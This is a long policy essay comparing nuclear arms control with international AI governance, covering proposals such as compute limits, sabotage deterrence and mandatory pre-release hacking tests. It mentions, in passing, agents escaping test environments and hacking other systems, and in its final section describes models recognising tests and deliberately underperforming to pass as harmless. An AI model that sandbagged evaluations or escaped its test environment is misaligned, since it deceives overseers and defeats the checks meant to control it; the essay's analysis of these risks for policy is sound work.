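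If conflict was the main cause, more research of the same kind would have achieved little, but the neglected question of how to order the steps towards international control deserved much more work. Barnard and colleagues described in detail how control would operate once it existed. They left the order of the steps, including when the United States would give up its bombs, to later negotiation. They saw that the order "may be decisive for the acceptability" of the whole scheme, but treated it as a separate problem that nobody could solve yet. The American and Soviet governments then deadlocked over it. No one had a schedule ready to offer in which each side gave something up at every stage and neither was ever badly exposed, though such a schedule might not have satisfied Stalin.

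## How far does the nuclear case apply to AI?

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the failed talks of 1946 because they expected governments to face a similar problem with AI. They thought nuclear energy was the most promising comparison among the technologies that people have tried to govern internationally, which include aviation, chemical weapons and the internet. Politicians took the bomb seriously as soon as they knew about it, and many feared it could end civilisation. The science was difficult and moving fast, and rival countries were competing over it. Influential people in the only country with the bomb also seriously considered giving it up, which has rarely happened with a new weapon.

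Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the nuclear case is only one case. One shock at the right moment could have changed the outcome, so the failure of the talks is weak evidence that other talks would fail. They prefer to learn from the many smaller events within it, such as officials' reactions to new information. This evidence is also limited, because the same small group of people took part in most of those events, and historians know much more about the Americans in the group than about the Soviets.

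### What the 1940s suggest about acting early

Ten months after Hiroshima, the United States formally proposed a version of the plan to put the world's uranium under an international authority. In an ordinary year, the plan would have looked naive. Zaidi and Dafoe think radical plans can win this kind of support when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people already feel that normal politics has failed. Researchers cannot create either condition, but they can have a plan ready for when both occur.

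Much of the support was shallow, however. Some officials saw international relations mainly as a contest for power, and backed international control because it was popular and they could blame the Soviet Union if it failed. Byrnes set up the committee behind the American plan partly to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. The plan needed powerful supporters like these, but they dropped it when circumstances changed. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest, with Stimson in mind, that reformers look for officials close to retirement, who risk little and may want a legacy.

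Nuclear policy was also confused. A war plan of January 1946 assumed that the American air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Groves ran the system of secrecy but supported publishing an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Anyone who writes policy for advanced AI should probably expect officials to read it late, in a hurry and while relying on wrong numbers.

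Cooperation carried risks. Serious talks might have revealed how few bombs the Americans had, and inspectors in the Soviet Union would have found the sites that American bombers needed to hit. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would have exposed the other. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking could have solved this problem, which is discouraging for research centres because better-informed policymaking is most of what they have to offer.

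### How AI differs from the bomb

Governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology, while private companies build most advanced AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites a count of 51 notable AI models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Having so many developers makes it harder to limit who has the technology. But companies have to obey the law in a way that states do not. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that even countries without leading AI firms can fine a multinational billions of dollars. This makes national rules easier to enforce than any rule on the Soviet atomic programme would have been. The advantage will shrink if governments take over AI development.

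AI research is also much more open than the Manhattan Project was. An academic at Oxford can study AI systems directly, whereas almost nobody outside the wartime project knew it was building a bomb. This openness removes one of the worst obstacles to early policy in the 1940s. It also makes control harder, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it, and Klyman and Piliero note that removing its safeguards is cheap.

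The leading companies have become more secretive since Zaidi and Dafoe drew up their list in 2021, but their rivals are still close behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

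AI's commercial value mostly makes it harder to control. In 1946 nobody knew what nuclear power would be worth, so strict limits threatened few existing businesses. People all over the world already use AI, and any limit will cost somebody money. Klyman and Piliero add that AI has no equivalent of the separation between civilian and weapons facilities. Under nuclear energy arrangements with the United States, nearly 50 countries can run reactors but agree not to enrich uranium. The same AI system, however, can serve both civilian and weapons purposes. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, redirected their software to search for poisons. Within hours it had found 40,000 possible toxins, including the nerve agent VX.

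This contrast is easy to exaggerate. In 1946 the consultants failed to devise an inspection system because reactor fuel and bomb material overlapped, and the line that Klyman and Piliero admire owes a lot to later agreements. Because advanced AI is commercially valuable, the leading countries could also offer other countries access to it over the internet in return for not building it.

The danger from AI is harder to see than the danger from nuclear weapons. Everyone could look at photographs of Hiroshima, while in 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe described accident risks from AI as "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". The AI Security Institute's simulated break-ins of 2026 partly changed that by giving officials a measured example of misuse, including its price. The case that people could lose control of AI still depends more on argument, even after the agents' escapes from test environments.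 A test report is unlikely to move the public as much as a destroyed city did, so in this respect early agreement remains harder to reach than it was in 1946.

Verification is harder for software and possibly easier for hardware. A country can detect another's nuclear tests and missile sites without permission, and counting missiles doesn't make them useless. But a cyber-weapon loses most of its value once the target knows how it works, so governments will resist showing theirs to inspectors. Training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a single firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Inspectors could monitor chips instead of software, at least until dangerous training requires fewer chips.

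The most worrying difference is that the military value of AI has no obvious ceiling. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, extra warheads add little to its security, which helped Washington and Moscow agree to limit the warheads they deployed. A country that fears a rival's better AI may never feel it has enough. Still, it took decades for the diminishing value of extra warheads to lead to restraint, and the value of better AI might also level off. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if developers learn to make one class of systems reliably safe, they may see little point in taking risks for slightly more capability.

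### What other comparisons recommend

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the American research organisation RAND, compares generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) with four older technologies. Vermeer chose these technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments and scientists had handled them.

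| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (as of 1975) |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have gone better since the 1940s. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired it, including South Africa, which gave it up. The American government had much less success in keeping strong encryption from spreading abroad. It could not stop people from sharing software, and the constitutional right to free speech made its controls legally doubtful.

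Efforts to govern genetic engineering had one success and one failure. Scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments and then agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in California in 1975. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, against his own country's regulations. Vermeer thinks the first effort worked because a fairly small group of researchers agreed on the risks, and that a pause in AI research would probably fail without such agreement. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, even many of the signatories ignored it.

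Vermeer thinks the right comparison depends on what AI is like. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical parts that governments can monitor, he thinks an agency like the IAEA might work. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most of the rules to industry and technical bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, aggressive controls could fail, as they did with encryption, and it would be better for trusted scientific organisations to build shared norms, as they did for genetics.

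Someone who picks the nuclear comparison has already assumed that AI is dangerous and hard to build, and it would be more useful to debate those two assumptions directly. The AI Security Institute's results make it hard to argue that the strongest models are low-risk. How hard a capability is to build depends partly on the date, since one that only a few companies can afford this year may be cheap in a few years. A nuclear-style policy could suit it at first and stop working later.

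### A club with rules for its members

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider three main international arrangements. In the first, which they call NPT+, a few powerful countries keep the most advanced AI to themselves, agree on norms for using it, and compensate everyone else with economic benefits. In the second, countries accept verified limits on developing such AI. In the third, an international monopoly, one body controls the most advanced AI, much as the authority proposed in 1946 would have controlled uranium.

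NPT+ relies on the premise that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked. Of the three, only NPT+ has a strong precedent for a powerful military technology, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give good reasons why such arrangements are easier to set up. Powerful countries like rules that preserve their lead. They can impose export controls without the target's consent, and watching goods cross a border is less intrusive than inspecting what happens inside a country. The incentive to cheat is also smaller, because a tenth nuclear power changes the balance less than the first.

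Members of the club can still race each other. If the danger comes from building the system, limiting the builders to two countries may not help much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each country with an advanced programme has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. With 20 such countries, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With two, it falls to 18%, but over 50 years it rises to 63%. Non-proliferation gives the members more time in this example, but they still have to use that time to reduce their own risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that non-proliferation is not enough if the incentive to take risks never falls.

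An international monopoly would deal with the race by allowing only one programme, and it would require less invasive monitoring than verified limits. But it would also require states to give up some sovereignty, which the Soviet Union refused to do in 1946. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell which of the three options is most feasible, and recommend starting with steps that would be useful under all of them.

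### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) draw on a later part of nuclear history. Under mutual assured destruction during the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither dared to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI is creating a similar standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country close to superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished.

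They describe possible attacks of increasing severity, from spying and quiet interference with training, through open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, to missiles. Hiding a data centre would be difficult, because an underground one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, governments should make clear which projects would provoke an attack, put large data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

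The argument from nuclear deterrence is that shared vulnerability can keep the peace between countries that do not trust each other, without a long treaty negotiation. But mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, whereas sabotage of an AI project has to happen before the dangerous system exists, when outsiders can only estimate the project's progress. The closer parallel is probably 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had the bomb and could have attacked the Soviet programme before it produced one.

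Several generals and columnists wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear bomb, and so did the philosopher Bertrand Russell, according to one listener's account of a speech. Zaidi and Dafoe list the reasons why the United States did not attack. The public was tired of war, officials underestimated Soviet progress, and planners did not know where to aim. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and an attack would probably have started a general war in Europe. The threat of an American attack was real, but the Soviet Union finished its bomb anyway.

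Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a huge data centre is easier to find than a secret uranium plant, and that hacking one is much less drastic than starting a war. A modern government might well act where Truman did not. Still, it would have to notice the project in time, decide to attack, and succeed. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance of stopping the project would be only about 51%.

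Secrecy also makes the threat less useful. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. An attack that looks like a software fault can delay a project, but it cannot deter anyone from starting another. A government might also mistake a real fault for an attack and retaliate, which would be worse. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they want countries to use it to build up verification.

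### A verified halt

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want governments to stop AI development before it reaches superintelligence. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone can use to train a model. The agreement would ban training with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Officials would find existing chips, track new ones and check what people use them for. People could keep using current AI, but could not do research that led towards superintelligence.

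*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* extends the main idea of nuclear inspection, that governments can control a technology by tracking a scarce physical input. According to its notes, the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves some details to agreements between each country and the IAEA. The draft instead puts numerical limits in the treaty itself to make the proposal feel more concrete.

Numerical limits on computing can go out of date quickly. The recent open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the proposed limit. If better methods double what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing each year, a legal training run could match that model after about 2.3 years (log₂ 5). Scher and colleagues therefore need the ban on research as well as the limit on chips. Research is much harder to inspect, and the methods they propose include interviews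 and protection for whistleblowers.

Emery-Xu and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They reviewed arms-control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers giving up the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear exception, because its most powerful members had nuclear weapons instead, it has no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it. Klyman and Piliero recommend the Outer Space Treaty as a model because it limits what countries do with a technology rather than whether they have it. Emery-Xu and colleagues are less impressed, since the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting weapons in space by the time they signed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty puts its strictest limits on countries without nuclear weapons, while the draft would put them on the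 two leaders.

Scher and colleagues' best reply is that superintelligence would be a poor weapon if nobody could control it. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and a government that agreed would protect itself by stopping development, whatever its rivals did. The starting positions are also more equal than in 1946, since both the United States and China have advanced AI industries and neither has superintelligence. Zaidi and Dafoe thought equal nuclear and conventional strength might have made a bargain easier.

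All this depends on both governments believing in the danger, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. They also acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They drafted the agreement so that a text would be ready if leaders changed their minds, which is a sensible use of early research.

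Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could check that rivals had stopped. The criticism applies less to this draft, which includes verification and allows members to disrupt forbidden projects if necessary. The two proposals would need much of the same preparation, starting with a reliable record of where the chips are.

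### Should governments try to keep AI in few hands?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), as part of a wider argument that AI will spread through society gradually. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, so governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce the same restriction. In the meantime, everyone would come to depend on a few companies' models, and one flaw could affect thousands of products at once. A single leak could also undo the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient by strengthening the computers, laboratories and institutions that an attacker would target.

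The obvious reply is that chips are much easier to control than knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for every sale and inspectors to check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because manufacturers can design them to report their rough location and shut down if someone smuggles them abroad. Non-proliferation also does not have to be perfect or permanent to be useful. Nuclear non-proliferation failed several times, yet far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared.

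This reply is stronger against the claim that control is impossible than against the worry about concentration of power. A licensing system for chips would still leave a few companies and governments with the strongest AI, and could easily strengthen their position. Klyman and Piliero also observed in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download, so restrictions may delay dangerous abilities by months rather than decades.

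A delay of months is still valuable if defenders use it, so restrictions on the newest models work well with the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor advocate. But some defenders are slow. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems can run for years or decades without software updates, sometimes because the software's maker has gone out of business. A bank could probably fix its servers in six months, but a water company with twenty-year-old control software might need to replace the whole system.

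## Can sound rules be written before the evidence is in?

Whoever sets a limit on computing power has to choose a number before anyone has seen the system the limit is meant to stop. Critics of early rules doubt that lawmakers know enough to choose well, or that they need to hurry. They also worry that early rules will help the wrong firms or countries, and that interest in distant dangers will distract from present ones. These objections are all partly right, but they apply to different kinds of rule.

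### What lawmakers do not know

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the basic problem the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may adopt useless or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. In the similar Collingridge dilemma, people who wait at least learn what they need to know, but with AI they may learn only about outdated models.

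This happened to the first edition of the same report. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts had thought was out of reach. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, said he was one of them and added a note warning that policymakers would often have to judge imminent advances without much scientific evidence. The second edition covered research published before December 2025, and its evidence on hacking included a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in some real software. A year later, two OpenAI models had broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

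Rules can go out of date in the same way. Several governments use the amount of computing that went into training a model to decide whether it needs extra precautions. Developers have since found that a trained model does better if it uses more computing to work out an answer, and a threshold based on training does not count this extra computing.

Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Anthropic, an AI company. Its head, Dario Amodei, warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that if a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, trivial items will probably take up "95% of our compliance efforts", and some of the biggest risks will turn out to be missing from the list. He writes that this has happened several times with Anthropic's own voluntary framework. Anthropic has an obvious interest in flexible rules, but Amodei is also admitting a problem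 with his own company's work. If the people who build the models cannot write a good list for the next one, a legislature is unlikely to do better.

The best reply is that a government that waits will learn mostly what companies choose to publish. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders cannot repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The government's ignorance is therefore a good reason for one kind of early rule, a duty to disclose.

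The two mistakes are also not always equally bad, because a legislature can repeal a useless rule, even if not always easily, while nobody can undo a pandemic. The difference is much smaller for a danger such as online fraud, where the harm comes in many separate cases and officials can adjust as they go. Bengio and colleagues add that the evidence is already robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but rests largely on theory and laboratory studies for others.

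The objection is convincing against detailed technical requirements for models that nobody has built. It is much weaker against disclosure duties, or against giving an agency a general power and letting it decide later how to use it.

### Will AI spread slowly enough for people to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against non-proliferation, in *AI as Normal Technology*, is part of a larger argument about how quickly AI can advance and spread. They distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products. Individuals and firms decide to use the products. Finally, use spreads through society, which may require workplaces and laws to change. A sudden advance in methods need not cause sudden change at the later stages, because each stage has its own speed limit.

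The harm that mistakes can cause limits how quickly AI products can be developed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developing them took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars learn by crashing. Hospitals have similar reasons for caution. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already recognized.

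Wider use is slow because people have to reorganise their work. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, so it did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

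If AI follows this pattern, governments will have time to see problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading probably helped to cause. Regulators responded with automatic halts to trading. Besides resilience, they recommend making reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

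AI adoption by 2026 was fast but uneven. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, which had spread faster than the personal computer did, but adoption probably remained below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a later statement of what AI researchers agree on, estimates that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. That leaves well over a billion who do, though the figure does not measure how much they use it. AI has spread fastest inside the AI industry itself. According to Amodei, models that could hardly program four years earlier were writing most of the leading AI companies' code by mid-2026.

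The argument is much weaker for misuse, because criminals can ignore most of these speed limits. A hospital has to show that a tool is reliable before using it on patients, but a thief can keep retrying an unreliable one. AI's unreliability therefore protects patients but gives the victims of hackers very little protection. The cheaper of the two models in the AI Security Institute's test cost a median of $168 per run. If nine out of ten such attempts failed against a real company, each success would still cost only about $1,680.

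Narayanan and Kapoor also expect risks to come mainly from deployment, so they do not think the speed of research matters much in itself. The agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other systems are a counterexample, since nobody had deployed them. This is only one kind of incident, but rules about deployment would not cover it.

Slow diffusion also delays defences. If organisations take decades to change how they work, they will be slow to replace old control software and train security staff. Attackers may then adopt a new model within days while their targets take years to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most of the economy, and their essay is a good reason not to rush out new rules for hospitals or banks, which already have regulators. But anyone who accepts their preference for resilience should want work on it to start early, because that work will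 be slow too.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and put no probabilities on the alternatives. Someone preparing for a disaster with a one-in-ten chance of happening could agree with their forecast and still want a plan in case it is wrong.

### Do early rules help big firms or foreign rivals?

Rules can protect large companies from small ones because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. To use invented figures, a $5 million outside audit would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. A start-up might give up, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor.

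The usual answer is a threshold, so that only the largest models need the audit. This works well at first, but if the threshold is a fixed amount of computing and computing keeps getting cheaper, small firms will start to cross it within a few years, so officials have to keep raising it. The largest companies also have a subtler advantage that thresholds don't address, because they have the most staff to help governments write the tests.

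Politicians more often worry about foreign rivals. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. It would have to meet three conditions:

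- The lead it produces must last.
- Safety rules must slow companies down a lot.
- The extra speed must make the country safer overall.

Abiri thinks all three are false. On the first, the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, companies report that clear rules can speed up their work by reducing uncertainty, and environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. On the third, the same dangerous abilities soon reach everyone, so each country that drops its safeguards adds to a danger all countries share.

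The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because test scores bunch together as the best models approach full marks, even if one of them is still much better at harder work. Rapid catch-up by rivals could also support the opposite conclusion, since a country that slows down may lose its lead just as quickly. The comparison with cars is not very close, because car regulators knew which exhaust gases to measure, while AI regulators often do not know what to test for.

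A better reply is to ask how long a particular rule would delay developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the AI Security Institute's tests, which took four days. A rule that delayed each release by one week would use up about 4% of a six-month lead, while a six-month halt would use up all of it. The objection about rivals is therefore serious when a country stops alone, but fairly trivial when a rule requires short tests or disclosure.

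### Do distant dangers crowd out present harms?

On 14 September 2026, the science writer Philip Ball published a column titled *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. People have made this complaint for years. If officials have limited time, working on superintelligence leaves them less of it for biased hiring software or fake pornography, and technology companies may prefer to talk about hypothetical disasters rather than the harm their products already do.

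*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the complaint as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from present harms.

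The paper finds little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have signed prominent warnings, but so have many academics and others with no shares to protect. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and paid for the Oxford-Cambridge centre, so readers might expect the paper to be tough on this objection, but its point about causes is still reasonable. The talk could still have these effects, even though evidence for them is lacking.

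Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated various outcomes, including immediate harms. If warnings of catastrophe distract people, the first group should rate immediate harms lower than the control group.

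| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of catastrophe headlines, first test | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | −/+ none clear (+0.07) |
| Size of the impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

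This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms. It shows little about the effect of years of coverage, and nothing about ministers or grant-makers, who must choose what to fund from fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the view that influential policy agendas can hide well-documented harms, and treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

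There are some signs that institutions' focus on advanced AI is displacing attention to other harms. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition drops these topics to focus on risks from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues explain that they wanted to complement other work, including that of a new United Nations panel with a broader remit. This is a division of labour if the panel covers the dropped topics well, but otherwise governments will have less evidence on those harms than before. Most companies' safety plans also focus on weapons, hacking and autonomous AI, and cover illegal surveillance and sexual images made without consent in less depth.

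Some evidence, however, suggests that years of warnings about superintelligence have not distracted specialists from other risks. When Ojanen and colleagues asked European specialists in 2024 about AI's risks to democratic societies, the most common concerns were concentrated power (55%), disinformation (46%) and algorithmic discrimination (41%). Several said they worried more about these risks than existential ones. Only 22 people answered that round of the survey.

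Many critics in 2026 also do not treat the two concerns as rivals. On the day Ball's column appeared, Fight for the Future, which campaigns against AI surveillance, published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group demanded rules that would hold companies responsible for harm already done and prevent future harm. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *AI's existential crisis* that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth while companies warn of existential risks from their own technology. Both are complaints about accountability that do not depend on the warnings being false.

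Work on extreme risks can displace other work when both draw on a fixed budget, but nobody has shown that discussing extreme risks generally has this effect. Some early policies would also help with both. An agency that can inspect a model for dangerous abilities could also inspect it for bias if lawmakers gave it the staff and power to do so.

### Evidence before harm

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI and asked three experts to help the state find a better approach. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It deals mainly with what should count as evidence, and it takes no position on any bill.

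Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to consider simulations, comparisons with older technologies, and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, as well as records of past harm. In medicine, officials can often insist on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too immature for that. The AI Security Institute's simulated break-ins are a good example of this wider evidence.

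Three historical cases support the approach. The internet shows how early design choices can constrain later ones. Its first users were mostly researchers who trusted each other, and engineers have been adding security ever since. Consumer products show why public transparency and clear standards matter. Cigarette makers, for example, knew more about the dangers of smoking than they told their customers. Energy policy, where many interests compete, shows why simulations are useful. Climate models gave governments useful forecasts of warming decades before most of the damage.

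The cases support acting before all the harm has occurred, but they don't show that anyone can write rules for a product that does not exist. Researchers studied people who already smoked. Climate models rest on well-tested physics, but no equivalent theory predicts what an AI model will be able to do. For AI, the cases therefore mostly support collecting evidence early.

To do that, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that companies publish information about their safety practices and pre-release testing, and that the law protect outside testers as well as employees who report problems. They also recommend a reporting system for serious incidents, which would show what goes wrong after release, much as doctors' reports do for the side effects of drugs. Existing agencies might be able to deal with many of the problems it uncovers. The approach is "trust but verify", because a company that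 writes its own safety report can leave out the worst results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for incident reporting, because researchers need the information too.

Disclosure requirements are the early rules that best withstand the objection that lawmakers know too little about advanced AI to regulate it yet, since lawmakers need only know what to ask. They also cost fairly little. But disclosure does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so at some point somebody needs the power to block a release.

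Amodei gives one company's view of when there is enough evidence to write rules. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought laws written ahead of time would probably miss the most important risks. In 2025 it supported transparency laws, some of which are now in force. By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding rules, mainly because an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI posed serious risks to computer security. He compares the new rules to those for aircraft. Models above a computing threshold would need outside testing in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release.

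Anthropic would have to obey these rules too, but it already runs many such tests, so they might cost it less than some competitors. That is a reason to check the proposal's details rather than dismiss it. On timing, Amodei thinks that it was right to wait for clear evidence, but also that governments' recent steps are at least a year behind the technology and that Congress can take several years to act. If he is right, starting to legislate only once the danger is plain will be too late.

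### Working through a conditional rule

Lawmakers can do the slow work on a conditional rule in advance, because the rule takes effect only when someone observes a stated ability or event. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed rules of this kind in 2024. Companies already make similar promises voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many with "if-then" commitments. Several developers added extra safeguards that year because of such promises, so the promises evidently had some effect before anyone proved harm.

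The weakness is that the company usually sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. Under the OpenAI framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, the company must halt further development of a model rated "Critical" until safeguards meet a matching standard. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra with a "Critical" rating for hacking. The company may well have met its own standard, but when Bengio and colleagues wrote, there was no established system for checking a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

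A legal version of such a rule for hacking might have four parts. The trigger and the power to block a release follow Amodei's proposal, and the test resembles the AI Security Institute's. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Trigger.** The rule covers any model above a stated amount of training computing. It also covers any smaller model that matches those models on a standard set of hacking tasks, because training computing is an unreliable guide.
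2. **Test.** An approved outside tester switches off the model's safeguards and runs it 30 times against a simulated company network that the developer has never seen.
3. **Required action.** If the model takes control of the network even once, the developer may not offer its full hacking abilities to the public until the tester has checked the safeguards and the security of the stored model. Approved defenders can use it in the meantime.
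4. **Correction.** The developer can demand a second test on a rebuilt network within 30 days. The regulator can reopen a decision if new evidence appears.

The test can be wrong in several ways, and the simplest is bad luck. Suppose a model would succeed in 10% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it never succeeds in ten runs is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so about a third of such models would pass the test. With 30 runs, the chance falls to 4%. At $168 a run, 30 runs would cost about $5,000, which is trivial compared with the five months of work the institute spent building its network.

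More runs will not help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. A model that recognised that the network was simulated and held back could fail the task in all 30 runs and pass as harmless. A model could also pass because the tester gave it poor tools or instructions. A pass should therefore never be final. Companies would have to keep reporting incidents after release, and a serious incident would mean testing the model again.

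That works if the model runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can restrict it within hours, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A sensible rule would therefore require a wider margin of safety before a developer publishes a model for download, such as several months of ordinary use without a serious incident.

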